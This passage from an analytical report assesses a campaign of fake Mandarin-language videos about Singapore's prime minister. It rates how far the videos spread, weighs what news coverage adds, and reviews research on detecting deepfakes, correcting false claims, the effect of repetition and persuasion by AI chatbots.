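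| Category | How far the material has travelled |
|---|---|
| 1 | It stays in one community on one platform |
| 2 | It reaches several communities on one platform, or appears on several platforms without breaking out on any |
| 3 | It reaches several communities on several platforms |
| 4 | Mainstream media outside the platforms pick it up |
| 5 | Celebrities, such as well-known politicians or entertainers, amplify it |
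| 6 | It leads to a policy response or other concrete action, or includes a call for violence |

Judging from the published reports, the February campaign fits category 2 best. Ang's team found such videos on YouTube and TikTok, and the hashtags may have brought in YouTube viewers with different interests. Evidence that Singaporean Facebook groups or well-known people passed the videos on would support a higher category, but neither Ang nor CNA is known to have found any. Category 3 is still possible, because relatives could have shared the videos in private WhatsApp chats without any researcher noticing.

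CNA's and *Zaobao*'s articles do not by themselves put the campaign in category 4, if that category is meant to measure how far a campaign's message has spread as news, because both outlets told readers that the stories were false. CTi News would be a better example, since it presented claims from Chinese social media as regular news, but CNA has not shown that any of those claims came from the February channels. The ministry's reply to Fawzi does not put the campaign in category 6 either, because it was an answer about the campaign and the government declined to issue corrections.

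The story about an invented meeting in Jakarta in October probably ranks higher, because a former deputy foreign minister and an embassy had to deny it publicly. How far a story spreads depends partly on how much it matters to the people who see it.

### Publicity from exposing a campaign

News reports spread the videos' claims to people who had never seen them. The South China Morning Post reproduced CNA's text for an international audience, and Malay Mail summarised the alleged plot by Lee for readers in Malaysia. Most of these readers would not have searched YouTube in Chinese for news of Wong's resignation.

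In *The Oxygen of Amplification* (2018), the media scholar Whitney Phillips advised journalists to ask whether a story had already spread beyond the community where it began, because reporting on it earlier can give it an audience it would not otherwise have. The decision to report on these videos was borderline by that test. They had millions of recorded views, but there was little sign that people were discussing them elsewhere.

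Reporting also had clear benefits. YouTube terminated channels after someone, probably CNA, flagged them, and people who had watched the videos could learn that the videos were part of a coordinated effort. The headline on the South China Morning Post's version called the videos "fake" and did not repeat any of their stories, so people who read only the headline would not have picked up a rumour about Wong.

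*The Debunking Handbook 2020*, by Stephan Lewandowsky and more than 20 other researchers, concluded that repeating a falsehood in order to deny it rarely makes people believe it more. Psychologists had once worried that it would. The handbook recommends stating the fact first, mentioning the falsehood once, explaining why it is wrong and then repeating the fact. An article about these videos could first say that Wong is still in office and then describe the channels that claimed otherwise.

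Exposing a campaign can also make it look more powerful than it was. Meta uses the term "perception hacking" for attempts to exploit this by persuading people that an operator's influence is everywhere. Readers who hear of "millions of views" may picture millions of Singaporeans, although the videos could have reached a few thousand residents. News reports can reduce this risk by stating that the views may include bots and people abroad, as CNA's report did for bots.

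### Spotting a deepfake

The best-known evidence that Singaporeans might fall for such videos is a survey of 1,050 people aged 15 and over, reported in the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *CSA’s 2024 Cybersecurity Public Awareness Survey Shows an Improvement* (2025). The survey took place in October 2024, according to The Star's *Three in four in Singapore not able to identify deepfake content* (2025). Although 78% of respondents were confident that they could identify deepfakes, only 25% could tell fake videos from legitimate ones when tested.

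The 25% figure is hard to interpret because the agency did not say in its announcement how many clips it used or how many correct answers it required. Suppose people had to judge every clip correctly. With one fake and one real video, someone who guessed would succeed a quarter of the time (½ × ½), so the survey's result would be no better than chance. With two of each, a guesser would succeed only about 6% of the time, and a 25% success rate would mean that people judged each clip correctly about 71% of the time, if everyone was equally skilled and every clip equally hard.

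The same survey's results on phishing, which is fraud by fake messages and websites, depended heavily on the scoring. Two-thirds of respondents identified all the phishing examples, but only 13% also identified all the legitimate ones. Many people had presumably become suspicious of everything. Such a viewer might reject a false video about Wong, but also a genuine correction.

The survey is only indirect evidence about the February videos. Deepfakes have become more realistic since October 2024, so people may now be worse at spotting them. Most of the videos about Wong also seem to have used a narrator rather than a deepfake of him, and recognising that a voice-over is synthetic doesn't tell a viewer whether the script is true.

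### "Detection does not equal rejection"

Anthony Tung, the computer scientist, told CNA in discussing the fake Jack Ma videos that "detection does not equal rejection", meaning that people keep watching material they half suspect is synthetic.

An experiment with more than 1,500 Americans supports Tung's point. *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages doesn’t stop people from believing* (Hedrih, 2026) reports that researchers labelled messages about public policies as written by AI or by a human expert. Most participants believed the labels, but the messages were equally persuasive under either one and moved opinions by almost 10 percentage points. If the arguments were sound, it was reasonable to be persuaded by them whoever wrote them, but it is less reasonable to accept testimony from a person who never gave it.

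In *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) tested that case in three experiments with 175, 275 and 223 people. Two of the experiments used a 60-second video in which a fictional local official, John Carter, seemed to admit to taking a bribe. Before watching, some participants read a warning that the video was a deepfake. Everyone then rated whether Carter was guilty, from −3 (definitely not) to +3 (definitely yes).

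In the second experiment, people who saw the deepfake without a warning gave an average rating of 2.14, while those who received a specific warning gave 0.62. A control group, which saw a version with the confession drowned out by noise, gave −0.29. The warning therefore removed about five-eighths of the video's effect (1.52 of 2.43 points). Even participants who believed the warning tended to rely on the video.

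This probably overstates the effect a video about Wong would have. Participants knew almost nothing about Carter except what the video showed, and Clark and Lewandowsky acknowledge that the fictional setting may have confused people about what they were judging. A viewer in Singapore can check a story about Wong's resignation against the evening news, but may have little to check a story about a secret plot or a private remark against.

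*Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* examined a deepfake witness who accused someone not shown in the video. Giving viewers more reasons to distrust the witness did not make a warning more effective. The fake Charlie Munger in some of the YouTube videos is closer to this witness than to someone confessing, because he was talking about a country. A notice that the speaker was fake might therefore need to address the claim itself, for example by saying that Wong was still prime minister.

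Outside the laboratory, people may not think about AI at all. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026) analysed comments on an audio deepfake in which Sudan's army chief, Abdel Fattah al-Burhan, seemed to order an attack on civilians. A news presenter had shared the recording on X in March 2024. Only 10.3% of the comments mentioned the use of AI. Most people who distrusted the recording did so because it clashed with their political views. Some people believed it was real but explained it in a way that suited them.

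Comments come from people who care enough to write, and Sudan was at war, so this result may not hold for Singapore. But it fits Tung's earlier remark that the videos about Wong would appeal most to people with anti-establishment leanings. Such viewers might accept a story about infighting because it matches what they already think of the government. In that case, the videos would strengthen existing opinions more than they created new ones.

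### Familiar claims

When CNA exposed the TikTok network in July, experts at Nanyang Technological University said that repetition makes the claims in such videos familiar, and viewers may then begin to doubt what the government says. The aim was not necessarily to make people believe every claim, they said, according to Thairath.

Psychologists have studied for decades how repetition can make a statement seem truer, which they call the "illusory truth effect". Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino (1977), in *Frequency and the Conference of Referential Validity*, had students rate how likely plausible statements were to be true, in three sessions two weeks apart. Ratings rose for repeated statements, whether true or false, but not for new ones.

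*Prior Exposure Increases Perceived Accuracy of Fake News* (Pennycook, Cannon and Rand, 2018) found the same with invented political headlines. Seeing a headline once made people later rate it as more accurate, even when it carried a warning that fact-checkers disputed it. The effect was small and did not occur for absurd statements, such as that the earth is a perfect square.

The stories about Wong range between these extremes. Repetition is unlikely to convince someone in Singapore that he has left office while he appears on television every day. It could make a quarrel between Wong and Lee, or a decline in Singapore's port, seem more likely, because most viewers cannot check these as easily. The identical scripts on different channels could also make the claims more believable, since people tend to trust a claim more when it seems to come from several independent sources.

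None of these studies shows that familiarity with false stories reduces trust in government. That second part of the experts' account is plausible, but testing it would require tracking viewers' trust over months. It also depends on the same people seeing many of the videos. If most viewers in Singapore watched only one, repetition would have had little effect.

### What chatbot experiments can show

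Recent experiments on AI persuasion have mostly used chatbots. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged text messages with an AI or a human persuader for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. The AI was more persuasive than every human group, including elite debaters who had prepared for about eight hours, whom it beat by 4.6 points.

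When the researchers limited AI to the length and speed of human messages, it was no more persuasive than debaters who had received extra coaching. AI made about 37 factual claims per conversation without these limits and about 12 with them. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims, and participants mostly could not tell which claims were false. This is a reason for concern about the videos, since a 20-minute script has room for dozens of claims.

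When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted 2,782 participants again after five to ten months, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. A separate effect on charitable donations was no longer detectable after about four and a half months.

Opinions of politicians may be harder to move than opinions on policy. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) describes an experiment during the 2024 American presidential election in which about six minutes with a chatbot that supported Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her. That was about four times the effect of an average political advertisement, so an advertisement would move people by about one point. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) also found, in experiments with 19,145 people, that chatbots outperformed standard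 campaign advertisements.

A video is more like an advertisement than a chatbot, because it cannot answer a viewer's objections or choose arguments to suit them. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) compared conversations with two models to fixed messages from the same models. The conversations were 41% and 52% more persuasive, by 2.94 and 3.60 points. The fixed messages must therefore have moved opinion by about seven points (2.94 ÷ 0.41 and 3.60 ÷ 0.52), which is a large effect for text.

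Video does not seem to add much to that. In *The (Minimal) Persuasive Advantage of Political Video over Text*, Wittenberg, Tappin and colleagues (2021) showed about 7,600 Americans political messages as either videos or transcripts. People were more likely to believe something had happened when they saw it on video than when they read it, but video changed their opinions only slightly more than text did. For stories about Wong's fall, the effect on belief may matter more than the effect on opinion.

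Participants in these experiments also had a reason to concentrate, since researchers usually pay them, whereas a YouTube viewer can leave after ten seconds. But someone who watches a 20-minute video to the end has chosen to, and may be more receptive than an average participant or already agree with the video. The experiments were mostly in English, with American or British participants, and dealt with real policies rather than invented events.

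Even if each viewer's opinion moved by seven points, a generous estimate, the videos would have had a small overall effect unless they reached many people. In the middle case of the earlier illustration, where they reached 1% of Mandarin-speaking residents, the group's average opinion would move by 0.07 points. In the high case, where they reached 12%, it would move by about 0.8 points. The effect would shrink in both cases over the following months if viewers' opinions drifted back as they did in the experiments, although further videos could renew it.

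### Residents, viewers abroad and people who rely on Mandarin

The ministry is probably right that people in Singapore would see through the stories that Wong had lost power. Residents see him in the news constantly, and the claim became harder to believe each week he stayed in office. The ministry's view is less convincing for the stories about Hainan's port or departing companies, because many residents would not know the facts and someone worried about a job could find such stories plausible.

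MDDI referred only to "Singaporeans, and those who live here". Viewers in Taiwan or Malaysia know less about Singapore's politics and have little reason to check the videos' claims. They cannot vote in Singapore, but they might think worse of it as a place to work, study or invest. Large investors have better sources than anonymous YouTube channels, so the economic harm is probably small. The damage could be greater if viewers abroad passed the stories to relatives in Singapore, who might trust a family member more than a stranger's video.

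RSIS notes that language use in Singapore varies with age, education, income and immigration status, so a video that mainly reaches Mandarin speakers does not reach a cross-section of the country. Ang reasonably fears that an English correction may never reach people who rely on Mandarin. But people who read or speak only Chinese still have *Zaobao* and Mandarin television and radio news, all of which would have reported on Wong's work. The people most at risk of being misled are those who get most of their news from YouTube and chat groups, whatever languages they know.

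The government or a university could test the ministry's belief. Researchers could show one of the videos to a random half of a group of Mandarin-speaking residents, ask everyone whether Lee had tried to remove Wong, and then tell them the story was false. With about 700 people in each half, the researchers could usually detect a rise from 10% to 15% in the share who believed the story. Asking again a month later would show whether the correction had lasted.
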